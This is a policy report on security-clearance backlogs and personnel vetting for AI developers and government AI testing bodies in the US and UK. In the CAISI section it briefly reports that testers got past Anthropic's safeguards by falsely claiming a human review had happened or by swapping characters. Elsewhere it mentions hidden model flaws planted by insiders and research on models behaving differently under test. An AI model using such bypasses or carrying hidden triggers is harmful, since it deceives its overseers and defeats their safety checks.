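This relation is known as Little's law. In fiscal 2025 DCSA carried out 142,800 Top Secret investigations, 426,400 for Secret and 423,300 into people's suitability for government jobs. That comes to 992,500 a year, or about 2,720 a day. With 121,000 cases pending, the average investigation should take

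121,000 ÷ 2,720 ≈ 44 days.

Top Secret investigations take longer than this average, which includes many simpler cases. The same calculation gives 107 days for the 290,000 cases pending in September 2024. It gives 29 days for 80,000 cases, which is DCSA's target for the end of fiscal 2026 according to the council's supplement for the previous quarter. None of these figures includes adjudication time.

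If AI companies and testing bodies put forward 3,000 people for Top Secret clearances on the same day, the average wait would grow by about 1.1 days (3,000 ÷ 2,720 cases a day). The figure of 3,000 is an assumption, and probably a high one for the next year or two. If only a separate group of investigators can handle Top Secret cases, at 142,800 a year, the delay would be nearly eight days. Either delay would be barely noticeable nationally. By comparison, the backlog grew by 20,000 cases in the spring of 2026 for reasons unrelated to AI companies.

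Applicants sponsored by AI employers would join the same queue as everyone else. If these employers sponsored 3,000 people every year and each waited 243 days, Little's law implies that about 2,000 of them would be waiting at any time.

### Priority processing

There is a good case for moving AI specialists to the front of the clearance queue. Doing so for 3,000 people could save them months and would delay other applicants by between a day and a week.

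It is unclear how much time priority handling would save in practice. DCSA has long offered agencies priority investigations at a higher price, but there seem to be no public figures on how much faster those cases finish. Priority shortens the time a file waits for someone to pick it up, but it does little about a slow reply from a foreign university. To remove most of a contractor's wait, it would have to cover adjudication as well as the investigation.

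Priority also loses its value if too many people have it. The council's supplement lists requests for "mission-critical functions" among the causes of the 2026 surge, so AI testers would be competing with many other urgent cases. Important cybersecurity work evidently does not get an agency's recruits cleared at once. CISA, which helps build the hacking benchmark under the June order, had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

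### How far AI moves during one case

The non-profit evaluator METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", the length of tasks that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. At that rate, the number of doublings during a clearance case is the wait in days divided by 110.

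| Wait | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 75 days (Top Secret target) | 0.7 | 1.6 times |
| 146 days (Top Secret, government-wide, fastest 90%) | 1.3 | 2.5 times |
| 197 days (Secret, contractors) | 1.8 | 3.5 times |
| 243 days (Top Secret, contractors) | 2.2 | 4.6 times |
| One year | 3.3 | 10 times |

So if models can do an eight-hour task when a contractor applies for a Top Secret clearance, they should be able to do a task of about 37 hours by the time of the decision. The growth rate is better established than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every reanalysis of the data it tried. With a doubling time 10 percent shorter or longer, the horizon would still grow to between four and five and a half times its starting length over 243 days.

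The comparison has limits. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and a researcher who is good at designing hacking tests will still be good at it eight months later. However, the researcher may be cleared too late for the model that made the clearance necessary. The June order gives the government up to 30 days with a covered model. If a lab sponsored an employee on the day it handed over a model, the decision would come, on average, about seven months after those 30 days ended. An employee who applied on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed the order, could expect an answer around 31 January 2027, almost six months after officials finished the framework.

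Labs would therefore have to sponsor people well before they know which model or test result those people will need to discuss. That fits poorly with the 1995 rule that agencies may request eligibility only for a demonstrated, foreseeable need. An official could reasonably decide that a lab expecting to submit a model every few months has such a need, but a smaller company with one model in development would have a weaker case.

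### Applicants who give up

The council acknowledges that many qualified candidates have given up on government work because of the vetting process, but gives no number. In *Insights and Tools to Improve the Applicant Experience*, a RAND study based partly on interviews, Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026) concluded that vetting directly affects recruitment and retention. They also found that applicants have trouble tracking the progress of their cases. DCSA introduced online status tracking in early 2026, which may help.

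The available surveys are old and cover recruiters, not applicants. In July 2012, 48 percent of 472 hiring managers and recruiters said they had lost great candidates because of wait times, according to PR Newswire's *Hurry up and Wait*. This figure counts recruiters who had lost anyone, so it does not show what share of candidates leave. More recent evidence is mostly anecdotal. In ClearanceJobs' *Walking away from a three letter agency sponsored TS/SCI for higher pay*, an applicant whose case for an intelligence agency post had already reached adjudication asked for advice about leaving for a better-paid private job. ClearanceJobs replied that people withdraw "all the time".

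None of this evidence is about AI researchers. They have better-paid alternatives than most applicants, so they may well leave sooner. But someone already employed at a lab keeps a salary and has plenty of unclassified work to do while waiting. The risk of losing applicants is greatest among those waiting to start a government job, especially one that requires classified access from the first day.

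The wait also affects whom employers try to hire. In a ClearanceJobs survey of 152 recruiters, reported by Federal News Network, about 61 percent had changed their strategy because of slow clearances. Roughly 69 percent of employers said they were likely to hire someone who had changed jobs within the past year, which recruiters normally avoid. Someone with a clearance can move within the Department of War after about two days of processing, unless an unresolved vetting alert delays the transfer. A manager who needs a tester next month has a strong reason to choose a cleared generalist over an uncleared AI specialist, even if the specialist would do the job much better.

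## Vetting and clearing the staff of AI companies

Before an AI company's staff can do classified work, the company itself needs a facility clearance, which is the government's finding that it may hold or work with classified information. Anthropic's took 18 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That is more than twice the average wait for a contractor's Top Secret clearance. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would increase roughly thirtyfold in 18 months.

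Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a related case, gives the same 18 months for the facility clearance and the staff's personal clearances together, so it is unclear how long each took.

### What a facility clearance requires

A company can't apply for a facility clearance on its own. A federal agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must sponsor the company and show that it needs classified information for government work, usually under a contract. The voluntary framework for AI developers doesn't clearly count as such work, so a lab with no other classified business would need an agency willing to sponsor it solely so that it could learn its own test results.

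DCSA then checks the company's leaders. The industrial security regulation requires three people to be US citizens with clearances as high as the company's own: the senior manager, the security officer and the official in charge of preventing insider threats. Other directors and executives can stay uncleared if the company formally excludes them from classified information. A company whose chief executive is not a US citizen can put its classified work in a subsidiary with its own cleared managers, but the parent company's leaders may then be unable to see what the subsidiary learns.

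DCSA also reviews foreign ownership, control and influence. The company must disclose foreign shareholders with 5 percent or more of any class of its shares, non-citizens on its board, and significant foreign debts and income. Foreign links do not automatically disqualify a company. If a foreign shareholding is small, the company may only need to pass a board resolution, while a foreign owner with control may have to let cleared US citizens vote its shares.

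Anthropic told the appeals court in April that Google and Amazon were the only publicly held companies that owned 10 percent or more of its stock. Both are American, but the statement did not cover private or state-owned investors. Anthropic listed its shares in November, so foreign investors can now buy them on the open market. A cleared company must report significant changes in its ownership.

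A company can have a facility clearance without keeping classified material, in which case its staff read the material at a government site. To keep it at its own offices, the company also needs approved storage, and material in intelligence compartments requires a specially built and accredited room. Testing a frontier model in such a room is harder than reading a report there, because the model needs a lot of specialised hardware or a connection to an approved classified cloud.

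### Cleared staff at the main developers

Anthropic has said the most about its cleared staff, mainly because it has been suing the Pentagon. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the government's classified networks and at the national laboratories. The company also built Claude Gov, special versions of its models for national security agencies. These versions handle classified material that the ordinary ones may refuse to work with.

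Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, stated in a sworn declaration in March that, to his knowledge, Anthropic was the only AI company where cleared personnel had built the models meant for classified use (AIChief, *Pentagon & Anthropic Nearly Aligned, Court Filing Reveals*). Ramasamy may not know how other labs staff their classified projects, and he was giving evidence for his employer. Still, the declaration shows that some of Anthropic's cleared employees build models, and that clearances aren't limited to salespeople and lawyers.

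Other companies were slower to enter classified work. In February an OpenAI spokesperson said that moving into classified work "would require us to agree to a new or modified ...", and Google declined to comment, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). By 9 March, Pentagon officials had said that models from OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI were cleared for classified systems, according to OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026).

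This kind of approval covers the model but not the people who made it. A cloud contractor with its own cleared staff can run a model on a classified network without any of the developer's employees having access. When OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement at the end of February, however, it promised that cleared engineers would help the government use its models and that cleared safety researchers would also be involved.

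### When only a few employees know the results

Claude Gov is the best-documented case of a developer being cut off from its own model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. A monitoring system gives each prompt a risk score, which Anthropic also cannot see. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new version before it goes into use, and Anthropic only responds to their feedback and requests.

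Anthropic had a reason to stress this separation, because the Pentagon had accused it of being able to interfere with military operations. But the government did not dispute the main facts. The separation is also now official policy under National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which the White House published as *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

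There is documentation that the people who build a model may learn about its failures in classified use only if the government tells them. But no company seems to have described what happens when its cleared staff receive classified test results under the June order, so that has to be inferred from the rules.

Suppose the NSA finds that a lab's new model can reliably exploit a secret weakness in one make of internet router. It tells three cleared employees. The obvious fix is to train the model to refuse that kind of request, but the people who normally do this work have no clearance. The three employees have a few options, none of them very good:

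- They can ask the NSA for an unclassified summary, which may arrive late or leave out the detail that matters.
- They can tell their colleagues to tighten the model's safeguards for all network equipment without explaining why. This would also block legitimate security work, and the instruction itself might hint at the secret.
- They can fix the model themselves on classified computers, if they have the skills. But a model trained on secret examples would probably have to stay classified, so this would do nothing for the public version.

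Anthropic's model developers who hold security clearances may therefore be more useful for improving Claude Gov than for fixing a danger in the models the company sells to its other customers.

The split would also make mistakes harder to find. A model can fail a test because the testing software broke, or pass because the answer was in its training data. Engineers usually find these problems by reading the full record of what the model did. If only three people may read that record, and none of them built the model, a false alarm could delay a release, or a broken test could make a dangerous model look safe.

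Cleared employees might also gain influence that their colleagues can't challenge. Suppose a cleared researcher says a model is too dangerous to release, or a cleared executive says the government found nothing to worry about. Either may be right, but the rest of the safety team can't check the evidence. A cleared chief executive can at least hear the results directly, so the decision to release a model doesn't have to depend on a subordinate's hints.

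How much this matters depends on how good the NSA's unclassified summaries are. If the NSA can usually tell a lab what kind of request is dangerous without revealing the secret behind it, the people who built the model can do most of the work of fixing it, but they can't when the dangerous detail is itself the secret.

### Spies and insiders

Evidence is growing that foreign governments are interested in the staff of AI companies. On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on a charge of planting an audio recorder in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) describes a court filing that alleges he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried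 to recruit him for a new AI venture.

If the allegations are true, they support vetting and access controls more than they support security clearances. As a Saudi national, the engineer could not have had a clearance, and the recorder was in an ordinary company meeting room. His alleged contact with the royal is what an investigator would look for under the foreign influence guideline, but a check at hiring would have missed it if the contact began later. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers saw the case as a reason for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information.

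OpenAI's staff had complained about such controls for years. Five people told the reporters that anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, strictly controlled repositories, and that the main repository does not contain its model weights. One source said that a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security work in August, two months before the arrest.

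Companies are also hiring people to catch spies. Anthropic hired 9 people for counterintelligence roles in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November, according to data from the workforce data company Revelio Labs cited in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). OpenAI hired 9 in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and the chipmaker Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

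These numbers reflect the companies' concern about spies, not the number of spies. Anthropic and OpenAI have also grown quickly, which probably explains some of the increase. The hiring may make it harder for the government to vet people, because it recruits from the same small group of former intelligence and law enforcement officers as the companies.

Some of the new staff monitor their colleagues. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles. OpenAI has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. Meta keeps other staff out of the building where its Superintelligence Lab works, and even a senior vice-president needs permission to visit.

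Anthropic warned investors before its listing that people had tried to get jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. This is a problem for any check based on nationality, because someone using a stolen American identity would pass a citizenship check that an honest Canadian would fail.

### The Pentagon's claim about Anthropic's foreign staff

The Pentagon made its own argument about foreign staff during its dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Anthropic had refused to let its models be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In late February and early March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, and Anthropic sued.

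In a court declaration on 17 March, Under Secretary of War Emil Michael argued that Anthropic's foreign employees added to the risk. He pointed especially to employees from China, whose National Intelligence Law requires citizens to help its intelligence services. The citizenship rule for clearances is based on the same concern about coercion. The concern is reasonable in principle, because someone who trains a model could try to hide a flaw in it that activates only in certain situations.

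According to AIChief, Ramasamy answered that Anthropic's personnel go through the government's clearance vetting. That is a good answer for the cleared team behind Claude Gov, but not for the foreign employees Michael was talking about, because non-citizens cannot ordinarily get a clearance. The reply would be more convincing if Anthropic had also explained how much of Claude Gov comes from models that its uncleared staff built. If Claude Gov and the commercial model share the same basic training, a flaw in the commercial model could carry over.

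Michael's argument still has several problems. All the leading labs recruit heavily abroad, not just Anthropic. DCSA had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk before 2 March. The clearance does not settle the matter, because a facility clearance does not involve checking every uncleared employee, but the Pentagon must have known that a San Francisco AI company employed foreigners.

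Michael had also written a four-page memo on 2 March on why Anthropic was a risk. Its conclusion, which the court quotes, covers Anthropic's contract terms, its behaviour in negotiations and its "hostile" statements to the press, but does not mention foreign staff. In the 17 March declaration he also warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation, but he left this claim out of another declaration a week later.

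In August the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect, and its remaining argument specific to Anthropic was that it could not trust the company. But in September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

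Under either outcome, another lab that wanted to satisfy the Pentagon about its foreign staff would not know whether to clear more people, move foreign employees off certain projects or improve its tests for hidden flaws. One advantage of better tests is that they could also catch a flaw planted by an American.

### Government help with vetting

Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, directs the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies to protect the most advanced AI technology. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, along with threat intelligence, joint security tests and better protection for data centres. The agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to develop the partnerships.

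The White House did not specify what help with vetting means. An agency could check names against intelligence files, interview employees, or only teach a company's security staff what to look for. The memorandum does not make vetting compulsory or offer anyone a clearance. It also has no rules on what happens to an employee if an agency finds something worrying.

It is unclear whether any company has received this help. After the controls on Anthropic's models ended on 30 June, Just Security still treated such help as a possibility. The arrest at OpenAI came ten days after the deadline, but nothing in the reports suggests that the government had vetted the engineer or that OpenAI had asked it to.

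The government has information that a private employer can't get. An ordinary background check can confirm a degree and find a criminal record, but it won't show that a job applicant's former supervisor works for a foreign intelligence service. But the agencies that hold this information are busy with their own vetting, so a company that relied on them could have its applicants waiting in another queue.

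### Graduated vetting

The main alternative to clearing everyone is to match the checks to the harm each employee could do. Khawam and Schnabel's three-level proposal in Just Security keeps the strictest checks for the few who could move a model's weights or disable its safeguards. For them, it would adapt the government's guidelines for judging clearance applicants, add a detailed questionnaire, and continue the checks for as long as they have the job.

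The SL5 Task Force has proposed a standard with similar graduated vetting, monitoring and access controls. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest level in RAND's scheme for protecting model weights. This level is meant to withstand the most capable state attackers.

Graduated vetting protects a company's own secrets, but even the most thorough checks do not authorize anyone to see classified test results. A lab that takes part in the June framework may therefore need both a vetted workforce and a small team with security clearances.

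| | Security clearance | Vetting by the company | Company vetting with government help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A government adjudicator | The employer | The employer, on an agency's advice |
| Open to non-citizens | No, with rare exceptions | Yes | Probably |
| Draws on intelligence files | Yes | No | Yes, if the agency agrees |
| Can the employee see the reasons? | Usually, in a statement of reasons | In California, they can ask for an outside investigator's report | Perhaps not |
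| Appeal | A hearing, then an appeal board | Whatever the company offers | None proposed so far |
| Access to classified results | Yes, with a need-to-know | No | No |

Most leading US AI labs have their headquarters in California. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the nature and scope of the investigation in writing and get the person's written permission. The person can also ask for a copy of the report.

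Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. In his view, "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". He has a point, because sharing a report on how investigators discovered a candidate's link to a foreign agency could warn that agency and expose a source.

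But the right to see the report may be the only protection an employee has. Wei Su, the Army scientist who lost his clearance, knew what the investigators accused him of, so he could show that their reports contained errors. An AI engineer kept off a project because of a secret report might never learn that the investigators had confused them with someone of the same name.

Just Security suggests two ways around the California law. The government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about the person's access. Congress could also override the state's procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. Either would solve Lyons's problem but could leave employees without the written reasons and hearing that a contractor can get when DCSA intends to refuse a clearance.

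A fair version of this system would need someone outside the employee's chain of command to review disputed cases, with access to the secret evidence. Otherwise managers could use a vague security concern to get rid of a difficult colleague. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of confidential information. The dismissals did not involve vetting, but they show how quickly outsiders start to ask whether a security decision was also about silencing critics.

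Graduated vetting is supposed to let foreign staff keep working, but whether it does depends on how strictly a company applies the criteria. If the company copied the government's approach to foreign influence, an engineer who calls her parents in China every week would probably fail the strictest level. The company would then lose many of the people the system was meant to keep. It could instead ask whether she has undisclosed ties and limit what she can do alone, for example by requiring a second person to approve any transfer of model weights. This would carry more risk than requiring a clearance, but the second approval also protects against an American insider.

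Matching background checks to people's access works only if the company has limited that access. At OpenAI, according to former employees, engineers could read about sensitive projects unrelated to their jobs. In a company like that, a junior programmer who gets the lightest checks might have nearly as much access as a senior researcher who gets the strictest. Companies can also easily overlook the people who run their computer systems, who may never test a model but can often reach the files that contain it.

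Executives are another difficult case. A system that asks junior engineers about their foreign contacts but not the chief executive could miss a serious security risk. A company's own security staff would also find it hard to investigate the person who can fire them, so outside vetting would probably help most for the top few roles.

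## Staffing government bodies that test AI

The US government divides the testing of frontier models between two bodies. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, hires mostly machine-learning researchers and requires a clearance for only some posts. The NSA, which leads the classified hacking tests under the June 2026 order, requires one for every post.

CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the NSA's AI Security Center is now the Super Intelligence Security Center. The names changed because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

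### CAISI's agreements with developers

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. CAISI's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. All five developers participate voluntarily.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can measure everything the models can do, including tasks they would normally refuse.

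How many of the 40 evaluations took place in classified settings, if any, is not public. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the three companies' models "will be tested in classified environments". The official announcement states only that the agreements "support" such testing, which allows classified tests without promising any. Commerce also removed a section of its website about the three agreements that month without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

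At least some of CAISI's findings have been easy to share. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) describes earlier work in which testers got past Anthropic's safeguards by claiming a human had already done a review or by swapping characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed both weaknesses.

### Who works at CAISI

CAISI does not seem to publish its headcount, but its budget allows a rough estimate. IFP, a think tank, puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including part of a loan, and the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000. At that rate, CAISI could employ about 43 technical staff if it spent money on nothing else. The real number is probably lower because CAISI also has to pay for computing, although junior staff cost less and other agencies can lend it people.

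Every CAISI employee must be a US citizen, according to NIST's careers page for the centre, so non-citizens are excluded even from jobs that involve nothing classified. Most federal civil service jobs have the same requirement.

Clearance requirements vary by post. A CAISI job notice for a specialist in offensive hacking requires a current Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence compartments, because the duties need "immediate access to classified intelligence". CAISI's notice *Biologist Lead Large Language Model Chemical Biological Security Evaluations* has the same requirement. Notices for a researcher on the Frontier Assessment team, an evaluator of biological AI models and a manager of partnerships with AI labs list no clearance requirement, though a supervisor could still ask for a clearance later. The Frontier Assessment researcher would also help other teams assess cyber,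 biological and chemical risks, so people without clearances evidently work on the same subjects as those with them.

The hacking specialist largely connects the two groups. This person checks that test scenarios reflect the most important threats, compares a model's abilities with real attackers' methods, and briefs senior officials on the results.

Requiring a current clearance gets someone working quickly, but it greatly shrinks the pool of applicants. NIST advertised the post under a special hiring power for occupations in which it has "a severe shortage of candidates". A skilled hacker at an AI company who has no clearance can't apply, even if they would easily pass an investigation. The people who can apply are mostly in the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and their contractors, so CAISI has to compete with the NSA for them. Hiring this way also doesn't increase the number of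 AI specialists with clearances.

Pay is another obstacle. In December 2025, NIST advertised a job for an AI research scientist at between $120,579 and $195,200 (*Apply on USAJobs*). The counterintelligence jobs that AI companies have been filling mostly pay between $200,000 and $500,000, so a lab may pay its counterintelligence staff more than CAISI can pay the people who test models. IFP argues that CAISI will have to pay its senior researchers more than the normal federal ceiling, which NIST has special powers to do.

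Most of the people CAISI wants to hire work elsewhere. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that the vast majority of American AI security experts work outside government, and that federal hiring and clearance procedures are too slow to bring them in during a crisis. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* announced a fellowship to place experienced people in federal offices more quickly.

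Clearances and pay are only part of CAISI's hiring trouble. A researcher with a good job at a lab might reasonably worry more about the centre's instability than about a background check. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, gave up Anthropic shares and moved across the country to become its director in April 2026, and the White House forced him out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, Axios reported. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November, reported that the centre still had no permanent head and had lost staff, and that officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

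CAISI has also lost much of its freedom to publish, which matters to scientists choosing where to work. In June, the administration told it to stop publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. The halt may have been partial, because NIST's page for the centre lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish where possible and work alongside the NSA.

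### The NSA's centre

Much less is known about the NSA's testers. The NSA says its centre looks for weaknesses in AI systems, promotes good security practice, and works with industry, universities and other agencies. The agency does not appear to publish the centre's staff numbers, and its pay for AI testers is hard to establish. NSA recruits must be US citizens and get a clearance.

It is unclear how much testing of unreleased models the NSA has done. Defense One (2026) reported that in August an NSA official named Kosiba spoke of "a lot of conversations" with industry but did not disclose whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model. The article notes that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving a copy to test the security of classified networks. Only the last two would normally require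 cleared people to operate the model.

### Limits on foreign researchers at NIST

NIST, CAISI's parent body, depends heavily on people it does not employ. It has about 3,360 employees and 4,140 visiting associates across its two main campuses, according to Physics Today (2026). Associates can be foreign nationals, though employees generally cannot.

In February 2026 managers told NIST staff that non-citizens could stay for only three years. Boulder Reporting Lab's *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears* (2026) reported that the limit covered graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and that senior officials would also review their access agreements. Sources at the institute thought the limit could force out hundreds of scientists. One pointed out that a science doctorate takes five to seven years, so the limit would in practice exclude foreign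 doctoral students from every country.

Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026) reported that the limit counted time already served, and that researchers were looking to move to other laboratories and even other countries. In its first public statement, reported by Boulder Reporting Lab, NIST described the policy as a way to safeguard American science. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) objected that the policy would also restrict companies' work with NIST in new fields that rely on foreign talent.

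On 6 March NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, told researchers by email that there was no explicit ban on associates from any country and no mandatory time limit, according to Boulder Reporting Lab. Either NIST had dropped the policy or managers had announced something that was never formally adopted, but by then people had already spent a month looking for other work.

The policy probably had almost no direct effect on CAISI's employees, because they are all citizens, but it was a risk for visitors. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists guest research as one way to get involved, and this may be the only practical way for a foreign expert to work inside the centre. No published report seems to describe a CAISI guest who left because of the policy.

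### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's institute can hire from a much wider pool than CAISI can. Its non-technical posts require Commonwealth citizenship, settled status or something similar. For technical posts, however, it takes "almost all nationalities" and sponsors visas, according to UK AISI's *Careers*. American civil service rules make no such exception for engineers at CAISI.

Transformer reported in July that the institute also had more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding.

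British vetting has several levels. The table draws on the UK government's *National security vetting*, the institute's residence guidance, and the performance targets in the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023).

| Level | What it mainly allows | Usual UK residence | Target for routine cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline standard (not a formal clearance) | Ordinary official material | No fixed period | None; the employer does the check |
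| Counter Terrorist Check | Sites, people or material that terrorists might target | At least 2 years | 85% within 25 days |
| Security Check (SC) | Regular access to Secret, occasional supervised access to Top Secret | At least 2 years | 85% within 25 days |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular access to Top Secret | At least 10 years | 85% within 95 days |

The institute's adverts do not always match these residence periods. UK AISI's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, from August 2026, lists about five years of residence for SC. Another of its adverts, from earlier that year, gave about five years for DV, half the current figure. The rule may have tightened during 2026, or the adverts may reflect different guidance.

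No public count exists of how many posts need the higher levels. The institute's standard text says that adverts will state them "by exception", which suggests that a minority of posts need them, but examples are easy to find. The August post on biological models requires SC before appointment and then DV. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, a copy of a 2025 advert, requires SC and a willingness to undergo DV. UK AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* requires only the baseline check, with a strong preference for people who could pass the Counter Terrorist Check. That post is on a team that studies whether models hide their reasoning or behave differently under test.

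That team has access to several labs' private records of how their models reason, so the institute trusts some people without a formal clearance, including foreigners, with very sensitive company information. It treats weapons knowledge differently. In *Research Scientist*, a 2025 advert for a chemical and biological post, UK AISI made an exception to its usual openness to all nationalities because DV is "largely restricted to UK nationals". The 2026 advert has no such sentence, but its application form includes a question about whether the candidate is a citizen of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, the five members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

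| Post | Citizenship | Clearance |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, hacking specialist | US | Current Top Secret with compartments, before applying |
| CAISI, chemical and biological lead | US | The same |
| CAISI, evaluator of biological models | US | None listed |
| UK institute, researcher on biological models | No formal rule, but DV favours British citizens | SC before starting, then DV |
| UK institute, model transparency researcher | Any | None above the baseline check |

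Britain is stricter for two rather similar jobs on biological models, requiring its highest ordinary clearance, DV, where CAISI lists none. The two countries differ more in how candidates get clearance. According to the British advert, candidates don't need clearance to apply because the institute will sponsor them, and they can get DV after they start. Under CAISI's notices for cleared posts, candidates must already have clearance from elsewhere.

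The British institute pays £65,000 to £145,000, plus an employer pension contribution of about 29 percent of base salary. The top salary is about $189,000 at $1.30 to the pound, close to the top of CAISI's advertised range. This pay is generous for British public research. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, recently offered £45,505 to £51,465 for a post that also required eligibility for DV.

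British vetting is probably faster too, though the evidence is incomplete. In September 2022 the vetting service finished only 15 percent of Counter Terrorist and SC cases within 25 days. *Government Departments* (Jarvis, 2025), a minister's answer to Parliament, reports that the service has met its targets since April 2024. When asked in April 2026 for the longest waits, Jarvis declined to release detailed figures. If the targets are still those of 2023, most SC cases now take under a month. American contractors waited an average of 156 days for a Secret clearance in the last three months of 2025, according to ClearanceJobs, and that average covers only the fastest 90 percent of cases.

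AGSVA, the Australian government's vetting agency, reports that a Secret clearance took 53 days in the year to June 2026 and 70 days over the latest 12 months, which matches the target. Australia's AI institute does not appear to have published which of its testers need a Secret clearance.

### The case for clearing testers

Testers without clearances can measure whether a model finds software flaws, but they may not know which flaws matter. Suppose intelligence agencies know that a foreign military is trying to break into a certain type of water-treatment controller and keeps failing at one step. A test of whether a model can complete that step would be more useful than a hundred general hacking puzzles, but only someone who had read the intelligence would think to write it.

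Testing AI models' knowledge of weapons raises a similar problem, since the correct answers may be classified. IFP expects CAISI to develop tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with agencies such as the Energy Department. CAISI already runs the TRAINS Taskforce, a group for this kind of cooperation with members from across government. The partner agencies already employ weapons experts with clearances, which weakens the case for clearing many of CAISI's own staff. But someone at CAISI still has to be able to discuss the results with those experts.

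Clearances may also lead other agencies to take testers more seriously, since an official deciding whether a model is dangerous will probably give more weight to a tester who has read the same intelligence. CAISI's experience offers only weak support for this. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June export controls, and CAISI's director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, but the test results had little influence on the decision. Transformer attributes this to CAISI's lack of legal authority and a struggle among presidential advisers, and nothing in its account suggests that more clearances would have helped.

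The British institute has a mixed staff and more influence than CAISI. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its interim director used to be the chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic, in their published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, credited the institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with finding none. The institute's open hiring may be one reason, but it also has far more money, and CAISI may have reported findings that the companies did not publish.

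### Clearing everyone or only some

If a testing body clears all its staff, managers can move anyone to any project, the people who write a test can read the full results, and nobody has to remember which colleagues may hear what. The NSA needs to work this way because so much of its material is secret. But if a body that mostly tests commercial models clears everyone, it can hire only citizens who pass the investigation, and new hires without a clearance have to wait for one.

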